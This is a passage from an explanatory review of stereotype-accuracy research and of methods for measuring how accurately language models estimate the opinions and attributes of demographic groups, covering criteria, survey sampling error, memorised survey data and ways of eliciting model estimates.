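# Measuring how accurately language models represent groups unlike the majority of their training data

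## What stereotype-accuracy research measures and why it is applied to language models

Research on stereotype accuracy compares what people believe about a group with data on the group itself. A typical question is what share of Asian American adults have finished college. The US Census Bureau's figure for 2022 was about 59 percent of those aged 25 and over, so an answer of 49 percent is about ten points too low. Social psychologists have used this method since the late 1970s. The same method can be applied to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage or answer a question.

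In this literature, a *stereotype* is any belief about what a group is like, true or false. Everyday use of the word implies that the belief is faulty, but here researchers have to show that it is. The *criterion* is the data they check the belief against, such as a census, a representative survey or a record of behaviour. The *discrepancy* is the belief minus the criterion, in percentage points or some other unit. The *correspondence* is the correlation between a set of beliefs and the matching set of criteria. It is 1 when the beliefs rise and fall exactly in step with the criteria and near 0 when the two are unrelated.

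Estimates can have high correspondence with the true figures but also a large discrepancy. The Census Bureau's 2022 figures for college completion were about 59 percent for Asian Americans, 42 for non-Hispanic whites, 28 for Black Americans and 21 for Hispanic Americans. A respondent who guessed 49, 32, 18 and 11 would be ten points too low for every group, but the correlation would be 1 because the order of the groups and the gaps between them would be exactly right.

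Measured accuracy also depends on whose beliefs are compared with the data. Lee Jussim, a Rutgers University psychologist and a leading proponent of this research, gives a classroom example in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Thirty students estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups. Correlating the class averages with census data gives the accuracy of the *consensual* stereotype, the belief the class shares. Correlating one student's five estimates with the same data gives the accuracy of that student's *personal* stereotype. The class averages are usually more accurate than one student's estimates because some students' overestimates offset others' underestimates.

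Stereotype-accuracy research tests beliefs that describe a group, such as "most Dutch people support legal marijuana," by comparing them with a criterion. It cannot test beliefs such as "I don't like the Dutch" or "girls should wear pink." These may matter, but they do not describe anything, so there is no criterion to compare them with.

### From a definition to a measurement

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had little reason to test whether stereotypes were accurate because they assumed they were false. Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who developed the concept in *Public Opinion* (1922), described stereotypes as rigid. Richard LaPiere treated them as rationalizations of prejudice in 1936. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport defined a stereotype as an "exaggerated belief" attached to a category, though he allowed that it might have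 grown from a kernel of truth. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt point out in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (2018) that neither LaPiere nor Allport cited a study that compared ordinary people's beliefs with data on the groups and found widespread error.

Donald Campbell remarked in 1967 that nobody had data showing stereotypes to be inaccurate, but he still concluded on theoretical grounds that they were exaggerations. Marlene Mackie made the same complaint in the title of her 1973 paper, "Arriving at 'Truth' by Definition". In 1978, Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt published the first study to carry out all three steps, and McCauley did nearly all the research over the next decade. Jussim and colleagues speculate that the long delay was partly political, since a researcher who found an ethnic stereotype accurate risked looking like a bigot, but they are parties to the dispute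 over stereotype accuracy.

The logical case against defining stereotypes as inaccurate is stronger than the sociological one. If every belief about groups were inaccurate, it would be wrong to believe that two groups differ and also wrong to believe that they do not, which is a contradiction. If only inaccurate beliefs count as stereotypes, a belief must be proved wrong before anyone can call it a stereotype. Such proofs are rare, so researchers would have few known stereotypes to study. Jussim's chapter *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate*, in his 2012 book, adds that social scientists also hold beliefs about groups, and cannot define such beliefs as false while treating their own as findings.

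In 1993 Charles Judd and Bernadette Park distinguished three ways that beliefs about a group can be inaccurate. Suppose a survey finds that 60 percent of accountants are cautious with money and 30 percent enjoy taking risks. Someone who guesses 80 and 10 percent shows *stereotypic inaccuracy*, overestimating the group's stereotypic attribute and underestimating its counterstereotypic one. Someone who overestimates every flattering attribute of accountants and underestimates every unflattering one, or does the reverse, shows *valence inaccuracy*, whether or not the attributes are stereotypic. Someone who is right about the average accountant but thinks nearly all accountants are close to that average shows *dispersion inaccuracy*, which means seeing a group's members as more alike, or more varied, than they are. Judd and Park supplied formulas for these errors, which matter here because a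 single overall score can hide all three.

### What the method found about people

*Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015), the usual reference point, reviews more than 50 studies. The table gives the share of correlations above .50 in studies whose criterion matched the group well, such as those that compared beliefs about African Americans with census data on African Americans.

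| What the belief was about | Consensual correlations above .50 | Personal correlations above .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no data |
| Other (occupations, college majors and the like) | 96% | 63% |

The left-hand column supports the review's best-known claim, that shared stereotypes about race and gender closely match the facts. The right-hand column gives weaker support for the accuracy of personal stereotypes. The reviewers describe about half of personal stereotypes as having correlations above .50, but under a fifth of those about race do. Averaging people's beliefs can produce a very accurate result even when most of the individuals are only moderately accurate. Jussim and colleagues later put typical correlations in the United States and Canada at .70 or higher for shared beliefs about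 demographic groups and somewhat above .40 for personal ones. The latter is close to the 2015 review's threshold for calling a correlation accurate.

The reviewers found 34 studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes. Where a study allowed the size of error to be calculated, a plurality or majority of the consensual judgments were close enough to the criterion to count as accurate. The errors more often understated real differences between groups than exaggerated them, although Allport's definition predicts exaggeration.

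Allport appears to be right about political stereotypes. Americans know which way Democrats and Republicans differ, and their estimates correlate well with partisans' actual positions, but they typically overstate the gap by half a standard deviation or more. This result has held up across laboratories and decades for morals, values, traits and policy views (e.g. Graham, Nosek and Haidt's 2012 study of moral stereotypes). The strongest partisans exaggerate most. All the studies the reviewers found came from the United States.

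Stereotypes of national character were the least accurate. When researchers compare beliefs about what Italians or Canadians are like with personality questionnaires filled in by Italians and Canadians, the correlations are close to zero. Only 4 percent of the correlations in the review exceeded .50 when the criterion was a standard inventory of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan found high accuracy in 2008 when they used behaviour as the criterion, but the reason for the difference remains unsettled.

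A newer and larger synthesis on gender, by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, covers 57 studies published between 1975 and 2021. According to *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), beliefs had the direction right in 85 percent of 673 comparisons with measured differences. The average correlation was .77 for consensual beliefs and .54 for individuals. People underestimated the differences between men and women in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, and overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. An older study, *Perceived versus meta-analytic effect sizes* (1994), found that people were more likely to judge gender differences accurately or underestimate them than to overestimate them. So there is no general human tendency to exaggerate that could serve as a baseline for judging a model, because the direction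 of the error depends on the subject matter.

Eagly and Hall also found that accuracy dropped when they removed direction and correlated only the sizes of the differences. An invented example shows why. Suppose the true differences between men and women on four traits are 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8 standard deviations, where plus means that men score higher. A respondent who knows which sex scores higher on each trait but nothing about the size of the differences, and who answers "half a standard deviation" every time, gets a correlation of .86 with direction included.

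### What the critics dispute

Researchers disagree about how much these correlations prove, and one objection concerns the choice of attributes. Researchers can test only beliefs for which someone has collected data, which favours college completion and occupation over laziness or trustworthiness. The most harmful beliefs may be ones for which no data exist. Jussim accepts this limit but replies that without a criterion, nobody can claim that a belief is inaccurate either. That is a fair reply, but "stereotypes are accurate" is still a claim about a sample of attributes that nobody drew at random. Eagly and Hall's results show how much the choice of attributes can matter. A study mostly about occupations would find that people understate gender differences, while one mostly about personality would find that they overstate them.

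The choice of criterion raises similar trouble. National stereotypes look worthless against questionnaires and good against behaviour, and both are respectable measures. People who fill in a questionnaire may be comparing themselves with their compatriots, so that a punctual nation rates itself as only averagely punctual. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein list this among several possible explanations and leave the matter open. They also note that badly matched samples, such as psychology undergraduates standing in for a whole population, tend to make beliefs look less accurate than they are. Outside North America the picture stays mixed even when personality is not at issue. Lönnqvist and colleagues found little accuracy in beliefs about the values of Finland's ethnic groups in 2012, while Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær reported in 2016 that Danes estimated quite accurately how many members of 70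 immigrant groups drew public benefits. (Kirkegaard co-founded the journal that published the Danish result.)

Jussim compares accuracy correlations of .50 and .80 with effects in the rest of social psychology, only about 5 percent of which exceed .50. The comparison seems generous, because most of those effects relate two different things, such as an experimental treatment and a later behaviour. An accuracy correlation relates estimates of a quantity to the quantity itself, so one would hope for a high number. In the Nautilus magazine article *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes?*, Jussim also equates a correlation of .50 with being right 75 percent of the time, and .80 with 90 percent. This rule, which halves the correlation, in points, and adds 50, suits choices between two equally common options but can mislead elsewhere. For example, a respondent might guess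 college shares of 42, 59, 21 and 28 percent for the four groups above, putting whites ahead of Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans ahead of Black Americans. The correlation is .60, which the rule converts to 80 percent right, but the respondent ranks only four of the six pairs of groups correctly. The guesses are also off by 12 points on average, though the overestimates and underestimates cancel to a mean discrepancy of zero.

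Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian, psychologists then at the University of Illinois, made a more radical objection, based on the distinction between statistical beliefs ("fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus") and generic ones ("mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus"). People accept the generic sentence although almost no mosquito fits it, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Generic beliefs therefore depend only loosely on how many members of a category fit them. They can also mislead, because people who hear an unfamiliar generic claim mostly assume that it holds for over 90 percent of the category. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, asking for percentages does not measure them, and if they are statistical beliefs, the percentages may be accurate but have little effect on people's judgments. In an experiment by Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012),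 both kinds of belief affected what people expected of an unfamiliar member of a category, but the effect of generic beliefs was 53 percent larger.

Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian never measured how many stereotypes are generic or showed what people mean by generic sentences. He himself agrees that "Alaska is cold" without supposing that every day in Juneau is freezing. He also argues that if people had no grasp of the statistics, their estimates would correlate with the criteria at around zero, and they do not. He accepts that national and political stereotypes are often wrong, and says he would change his mind if a run of new studies mostly failed to find accuracy.

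Bian and Cimpian grant that most people could report the statistics but dispute whether people use them, so Jussim's last argument is against a position they did not take. The accuracy studies provide little evidence about use, because they measure people's estimates. In other experiments that Jussim can cite, people given clear information about an individual rely on it and largely set the stereotype aside. Those experiments do not show how people judge a stranger when they know only the stranger's group.

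### How a model comes to hold beliefs about groups

The dispute over generic beliefs matters for language models because they learn about groups from sentences of both kinds. In the first stage of training, the developer's software hides the next word of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. It does this trillions of times, over text that includes census reports and encyclopedias but also novels, jokes and angry forum posts. No one enters facts about women or Nigerians by hand. The model instead acquires tendencies, such as giving "her" a higher probability than "his" after "the nurse picked up". A model's *belief* is shorthand for the answers these tendencies produce, and the term implies nothing about an inner life.

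Frequency in text is a poor guide to frequency in the world. Writers mention what is remarkable and leave out what everyone knows, so the statement "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" probably appears far more often than the fact that under 1 percent of them do. A model may learn the general statement, the figure, or both, and produce one or the other depending on how the question is worded. Developers then train the model further on human judgments of its answers, partly to stop it giving offence, which could push its estimates away from the text it learned from. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein describe a similar possibility in people, who may understate real group differences because they want to be egalitarian. It is hard to predict from a model's training whether either effect will dominate, which is a good reason to measure the model's accuracy.

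Some people also write much more of the training text than others. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects. They reported that 96 percent of the samples in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 percent of the world's population. Training text is skewed in the same direction. English made up 93 percent of the words used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. It accounts for over two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many developers start, though only about one person in twenty speaks it as a first language. Later models train on more languages, but their developers seldom publish the breakdown. People who are old, poor or offline also write less of the web in any language.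 Outsiders write much of the text about such groups, so a model may have seen a great deal of text about rural Nigerians, very little of it written by them.

A model may still be accurate about groups that are thinly documented in its training data, since one official table may be enough to give it an accurate estimate. More text may also mislead it, because a group that writes constantly about itself may flatter itself. However, Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein expect people's accuracy to rise with education and with contact with the group, and text is the closest a model comes to contact. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that models make larger errors about thinly documented groups. The human benchmark is also weakest for such groups. The reviewers found little data on how accurate African, Asian, Middle Eastern or South American perceivers are, so the benchmark of .70 mainly describes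 what North Americans believe about one another.

It is also unclear which human accuracy figure a model should have to match. A model has learned from millions of writers, which suggests the consensual standard, but asking one model the same question thirty times differs from polling Jussim's classroom. The thirty answers come from the same training history, so averaging them removes random variation but not the error they share.

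Researchers who study language models have begun to draw on this literature. Two 2025 papers, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* and *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, cite Judd and Park. Two uses of models give this work practical importance. Some people ask a model what a group is like, and the reply is a *direct estimate*. Others tell a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Black woman from Ohio, repeat this with hundreds of profiles, and treat the result as a poll. Each profile is a *simulated respondent*, and the practice is called silicon sampling. Pew Research Center, which polls only real people, says that some companies now do this instead of asking the public, and Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, reports on simulated focus groups for political campaigns. As Silver Bulletin's *AI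 polls are fake polls* argues, such a sample gathers no new data. A simulated Republican's answers are the model's stereotype of Republicans, in the neutral sense of the word, and researchers can check their accuracy as they would for any other belief.

Language models performed poorly in the first checks. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues at Pew, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris), published by Verasight, which sells surveys of human respondents, found average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, and of 8 points for demographic subgroups. More personal detail does not fix the problem. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in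 which "digital twins", simulations of particular individuals, failed to replicate those individuals' views.

An average error in points does not show what kind of mistake a model makes. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the Pew researchers report that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. In Judd and Park's terms, this is partly an error of dispersion. The kind of mistake can also depend on how the model is asked. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, both since superseded, answer as assigned personas and, separately, predict how whole groups would answer. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the group from the answers. The classifier did little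 better than chance in most domains on the persona answers, but on GPT-4o mini's predictions about groups it was right more than 90 percent of the time in several domains, far above any result from the human data.

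## Choosing the groups, the attributes and the ground truth

A criterion fits a belief if it describes the same population, attribute and period. The Census Bureau's college figures cover adults aged 25 and over. If a researcher asks a model what share of "Asian Americans" have finished college, the question also includes children, and the correct answer is well below the Census figure of 59 percent. Gallup found that support for legal same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 68 percent in 2025. A model that answers 50 percent is wrong about both years but right about 2012, and its answer may blend periods because its training text spans decades. Stating the age range and the year in the question removes most of this ambiguity.

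The 2015 review by Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein gives some idea of how much a poor match can matter. The reviewers called a criterion sample well matched if it came from the census, a nationally representative survey or a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of the group. They called it haphazard if, say, undergraduates stood in for all African Americans, though the same undergraduates would be a good match for a belief about students at their own university. For gender, 94 percent of consensual correlations were above .50 with well-matched samples, compared with 80 percent with haphazard ones. The corresponding shares were 96 and 50 percent for occupations and other miscellaneous groups, and 43 and 4 percent for national character.

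The 4 percent figure for national character comes only from studies that used a Big Five personality questionnaire as the criterion. The kind of evidence therefore changed along with the quality of the sample, so poor sampling may not be the main reason the figure is low.

### When questionnaires and behaviour disagree

The best-known finding against national stereotypes relies on such questionnaires. In *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures*, Terracciano and colleagues (2005) compared 3,989 people's descriptions of the typical member of a culture with average personality scores, which came from people's ratings of themselves and of others. The two did not match, and the researchers concluded that the stereotypes were unfounded.

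The averages may be at fault, since people may be rating themselves against others in their own country. Psychologists call this the *reference-group effect*. If the average person is two minutes late in one country and twenty minutes late in another, both may give themselves 3 out of 5 for punctuality, and the two national averages will be equal. In a 2002 experiment, Steven Heine and colleagues asked Canadians who knew Japan and Japanese who knew Canada how independent they were. The Canadians scored as more independent, as expected, only when people compared themselves with the other country. But Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries*, object that these people may have compared themselves with a stereotype of the other country, which would make the result little use for checking stereotypes.

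Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, used behaviour as the criterion instead. They studied conscientiousness, which should show in things like the accuracy of a country's clocks and the efficiency of its postal clerks. National stereotypes had an average correlation of .61 with these behaviours, while the correlations for average self-ratings and peer ratings ranged from −.43 to .06 (Heine and Buchtel, 2009). So for this trait, the stereotypes predicted behaviour better than the questionnaires that Terracciano and colleagues had used to discredit them.

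The questionnaires also agree poorly with one another. National scores for the same trait on two standard Big Five inventories correlated at only .22 to .45. Openness on one inventory correlated more strongly with extraversion on the other (.73) than with openness (.27).

Still, the reversal covers only conscientiousness, the one trait of the five for which Heine and Buchtel could find cross-national data on behaviour. How well clocks and post offices work also depends on how rich a country is. People might judge a nation's conscientiousness by how well its services run, in which case the stereotype and the criterion would agree regardless of how conscientious its citizens are.

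Mõttus and colleagues tested the reference-group explanation by asking people in 21 countries to rate their own conscientiousness and that of 30 fictional characters, one of whom works twelve-hour days and last took a holiday five years ago. If people in some countries rate themselves low because they judge harshly, they should rate the characters low too. But the sample a person belonged to typically explained only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings of the characters, compared with 9 percent for self-ratings. Correcting for national standards left the ranking of countries much the same, and countries with higher self-ratings still tended to be poorer and have shorter life expectancy. However, many of the character descriptions were rather abstract, so the test may have missed some of the effect.

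Differences in how people answer and in who is sampled can also distort national averages. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) points out that Japanese respondents use the ends of a rating scale less than Americans do, and that Asians are less likely to inflate their scores on desirable traits. Many of the national averages come from students, whom universities select differently in different countries.

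It is also possible that the questionnaires are right. In *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes*, McCrae, Chan, Jussim and colleagues (2013) defended national averages as criteria and found only a weak relation between stereotypes and assessed traits in 26 cultures, although Jussim argues that most stereotypes are accurate. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reports that northern and southern Italians agree on how they differ, but direct personality ratings do not distinguish the two groups. That evidence is suggestive at best, because someone rating a friend from Naples may be comparing her with other Neapolitans.

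Asking language models precise questions avoids some of this trouble. If a researcher asks a model what average score Japanese adults give themselves on a particular questionnaire, the questionnaire results are the right criterion, even if they are a flawed measure of personality. If the question is how punctual Japanese people are, the researcher needs data on punctuality. A model could answer both questions correctly and still look badly wrong if the researcher scored the second answer against the questionnaire.

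### Censuses, probability surveys and online samples

Census counts are the most reliable ground truth, but governments record only a few attributes, such as age, race, schooling and work. Census counts also miss people. The US Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5 percent and Black residents by about 3 percent, while slightly overcounting non-Hispanic whites and Asian Americans. Many official figures come from samples, including the college-completion figures, which come from the Current Population Survey of about 60,000 households.

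For opinions and values, the best ground truth usually comes from probability surveys, which select people at random. Pew Research Center recruits its American Trends Panel by drawing residential addresses at random, so that nearly every US adult has a chance of selection. The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked American attitudes since 1972, and the World Values Survey asks similar questions in dozens of countries. These surveys rely on self-report, which is fine for opinions but a problem for behavior that people misreport, such as drinking or churchgoing.

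Online opt-in samples are cheaper but less accurate. Anyone who sees an advertisement can join, often for a reward, and some people answer at random to collect it. Pew Research Center found that these "bogus respondents" disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In its 2023 benchmarking study, errors for those two groups were nearly twice as large on average as for the general population. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a poll in which 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, the figure was 3 percent. If the opt-in poll were used as the ground truth, a model's estimate of 3 percent would appear 17 points too low.

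Screening out bogus respondents does not reliably make opt-in polls more accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods, and matching respondents to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine respondents. Model evaluations sometimes include opt-in data. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of how well models simulate groups, acknowledges that its opt-in and crowdsourced samples may have larger margins of error than nationally representative surveys.

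Most surveys over-represent some groups and under-represent others. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting, which counts a respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person. The weighted figure is the one to compare with a model's estimate, but weights that make the whole sample representative may not do the same for a subgroup. For example, a pollster can match the sample to the population on age and race separately and still have young Black respondents who are mostly college graduates.

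The data also limit which groups a researcher can test. Many surveys record Indian Americans and Laotian Americans only as Asian, although about three quarters of Indian American adults have a bachelor's degree, compared with under a fifth of Laotian American adults. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, analysed GSS respondents as Protestant, Catholic, "other religion" or none. Because "other religion" combines Muslims with Jews and Hindus, it cannot be used to check how accurately a model represents Muslims.

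### Why small groups are hard to check

The standard error of a proportion *p* from a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It measures how much the sample figure typically differs from the true one. The table assumes a true figure near 50 percent, where the standard error is largest. The last column gives the size of model error that the comparison would detect four times out of five.

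| People in the sample | Standard error | 95% margin | Model error detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 340 | 2.7 points | ±5.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |

If a model estimates college completion among Asian Americans at 49 percent when the true figure is 59 percent, a survey of 1,000 of them would almost certainly reveal the error, but a survey of 50 usually would not. Subgroups this small are common. Only 21 of Huang and Lee's 340 respondents were in the lowest education group.

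Weighting increases the sampling error further. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a survey of *n* people is only as informative as *n*/*d* random respondents, where *d* is the *design effect*, the factor by which the survey's design and weighting inflate the variance. With a design effect of 2, a subgroup of 50 is only as informative as 25 random respondents, and the standard error rises to 10 points.

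Small samples also make models look less accurate than they are. A model that gave the true percentage for every group would appear to be off by 1.3 points on average when compared with samples of 1,000, and by 5.6 points when compared with samples of 50. A researcher who ignored this would conclude that the model was over four times as accurate about the group with the larger sample. Anyone testing whether models do worse on minorities has to rule this out first, because minorities usually have smaller samples.

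Bang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the expected sampling variance from the squared error. If a model's typical (root-mean-square) error is 9 points across many questions, its mean squared error is 81. For samples of 50 and percentages near one half, sampling accounts for 50 of that. The remaining 31 corresponds to a model error of about 5.6 points. The subtraction works only as an average over many questions, because the sample for any one question may be almost exactly right or far off.

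A larger sample is a better remedy, and researchers can sometimes make one by pooling years. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) combined the GSS waves from 2016 to 2024 for 14,704 usable respondents. Pooling loosens the match on period, because the criterion becomes an average over eight years in which some opinions changed. The same benchmark uses 91,774 respondents from 63 countries in the World Values Survey, or about 1,460 per country, but dividing each country by sex, urban or rural residence, three age bands and three levels of education would leave only about 40 people per cell.

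### Surveys that a model may have memorised

Results from the GSS and similar surveys have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on them. Memorised results are useful to someone who asks the model for a published figure, such as the college completion rate in a census table. But researchers often want to know how accurate a model would be about groups and questions for which nobody has published an answer, and testing it on results it has memorised would overstate that accuracy.

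Bang and colleagues found signs of memorisation. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate on average. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), but between 13 and 79 on six other survey programmes. No other model exceeded 91 on the GSS.

Some researchers think results for subgroups are less vulnerable to leakage. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with a 2022 election survey that predates the model's training cutoff. It treats leakage as possible but considers it unlikely that the training data included tables broken down by demographic group. Hu and colleagues argue that even a model that had seen thousands of individual responses would have to learn how to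 combine them into a distribution for any subgroup. That is a good argument about raw data files, but it does not cover tables of subgroup results, which pollsters routinely publish.

The results of Bang and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because they hint that Claude Fable 5.2 had learned GSS subgroup results as well. For 20 GSS subgroups, its estimates were worth 4.7 times as many respondents as the assumption that every subgroup matches the whole population. For party groups in new polls, the ratio was 3.2. GPT-6 Astra's ratio was lower for the GSS subgroups (1.7) than for the party groups (2.2). This evidence is weak because the questions and groups differ between the two sets.

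Researchers can also ask a model to recite the published figures. A correct recital would be strong evidence that the model had memorized them, but a failed one would not rule out memorization, since a partly remembered table could still make its estimates more accurate. Memory seems to matter less when models play individual respondents. In the GSS sample that Huang and Lee used, 43 percent had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answering for the same people one at a time, gave that answer for between 5 and 28 percent of them.

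Using polls from after the training cutoff is the cleanest way to avoid testing memorised results. Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, and their sixteen models ranked almost exactly as they had on the older surveys (a rank correlation of .98). Memorisation therefore seems to have had little effect on the ranking. However, all the new polls came from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and five countries in continental Europe. New polls of Nigerians or Indonesians are much scarcer, so this check is hardest to run on the groups that training text covers least.

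### Which attributes to test

A hand-picked list of attributes can make a model look accurate or inaccurate. Suppose the true percentages for a group on four attributes are 40, 45, 50 and 55, and a model estimates 50, 42, 55 and 46. The correlation is .02, so the estimates seem unrelated to the true percentages. Adding two easy attributes, owning a phone (97 percent, estimated at 96) and working as a farmer (2 percent, estimated at 3), raises the correlation to .98, although the model's estimates for the original four are no better. The choice of attributes can also determine whether a model appears to exaggerate differences between groups, just as people overstate gender differences in personality and understate them in occupations.

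A list of attributes can leave out whole subjects. Psychologists developed the Big Five from English words for personality, mostly with American respondents. Heine and Buchtel report that Fanny Cheung and colleagues started instead from Chinese novels, proverbs and people's descriptions of one another, and found four broad traits. One of them, which covers harmony, thrift and tradition, was unrelated to any of the Big Five. A study that used a Big Five list to test a model's beliefs about Chinese people would miss that trait.

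A safer method is to fix a rule for choosing attributes before seeing any of the model's estimates, such as using every question in a survey or a random sample of them. To detect the errors that Judd and Park distinguished, researchers also need both stereotypic and counterstereotypic attributes, with flattering and unflattering examples of each.

Even with a good list of attributes, researchers cannot tell which ones a model would have brought up by itself. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, separate two properties of a stereotype. Direction is whether it presents a group as, for example, competent or incompetent. Representativeness is how much of the stereotype concerns competence. They asked GPT-3.5 turbo, a ChatGPT model long since superseded, to list characteristics that the culture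 associates with social categories, and scored the lists using dictionaries of warmth and competence words. The model described engineers and musicians as about equally competent, but used competence words much more often for engineers. It described Christians and Hindus as about equally warm, but warmth made up more of its description of Christians.

Direction explained only 5 percent of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6 percent for competence. The two measures were less distinct when the researchers used surnames instead of category labels. Direction then explained 37 percent of the variation for warmth and 27 percent for competence. Some of their examples are also weaker than they seem. For example, they treat men and women as similar in the direction of warmth because the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .056), but the difference was a full standard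 deviation.

Ratings of competence on a five-point scale would not show these differences in emphasis. Judging when the emphasis is wrong is harder. Nicolas and Caliskan compared the model's lists with human stereotypes and found a correlation of .50 for the direction of competence, but this measures agreement with people's beliefs, which may be inaccurate. A survey can measure how warm women say they are, but it can't establish how much of a description of women should be about warmth.

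## Asking the model what it believes about a group

After choosing a criterion, a researcher has to get a matching estimate from the model. The table shows five common ways to ask for one, using loneliness among older Italians as the example.

| Method | Sample prompt | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Stated average | "On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, what do Italians aged 65 or older score on average?" | One number |
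| Stated distribution | "What percentages of Italians aged 65 or older feel left out hardly ever, sometimes and often?" | A percentage for each answer |
| Simulated respondents | "You are 70 and live in Italy. Do you feel left out hardly ever, sometimes or often?" | One answer per run, over many runs or profiles |
| Option probabilities | "You are 70 and live in Italy. How often do you feel left out? (A) Hardly ever (B) Sometimes (C) Often. Reply with one letter." | The probability the model gives to each letter |
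| Coded free text | "You are 70 and live in Italy. Tell an interviewer whether you feel left out." | The category that a person or another model assigns to each reply |

A stated average and a stated distribution are both direct estimates, because the question is about the group. The average is easy to compare with a published mean but doesn't show how much the group's members vary. A stated distribution includes that variation, and the researcher can also calculate the average from it.

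As a shortcut, a researcher can read the option probabilities, which are the model's next-word probabilities for A, B and C, instead of collecting answers. If the software picked letters at random according to these probabilities, each letter's share over thousands of runs would approach its probability. However, many developers' services show only the few most probable next words. A model may also be likely to begin with "My answer is", in which case the probabilities for the first word are a poor guide to the answer.

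Asking for free text is closest to how people use a chatbot, but coding the replies into categories adds errors. If 20 percent of replies express loneliness, and the coder mislabels 10 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, the coded share will be 26 percent.

### Why the methods can disagree

Predicting one person's answer is a different task from estimating a group's answers. If 60 percent of older Italians hardly ever feel left out, "hardly ever" is the best guess about any one of them. A model that always gives its best guess will simulate a population in which 100 percent hardly ever feel left out, even if the distribution it gives for the group is perfect.

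Asking for a probability instead of a guess should solve this problem, but the probability may still be a poor estimate of the group's share. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer, about a randomly chosen member of Pew's American Trends Panel. Jev gave a 61 percent probability that the person would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, and 63 percent of the panel did. On a matching question about parenting, its estimate was 23.5 percentage points too high. On the workplace question, it gave only 20 percent for women who described their values as traditional, while the survey figure was 62 percent.

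Training is another source of disagreement. Developers train chatbots to give good answers, which tends to concentrate the probability on one or two options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this with a biased coin. They told models the odds of heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the odds in the prompt. The same models came much closer when they stated the odds or wrote out a string of 30 flips.

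### How far they disagree in practice

Meister and colleagues then ran the comparison on real opinions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and two early Claude models, all since superseded, on questions about politics, values and which books people would like to read. The groups included Democrats, women and people from particular countries. They measured error by *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two distributions to match. If the survey results for three options are 50, 30 and 20 percent and a model's estimates are 70, 20 and 10 percent, the distance is 20 percent.

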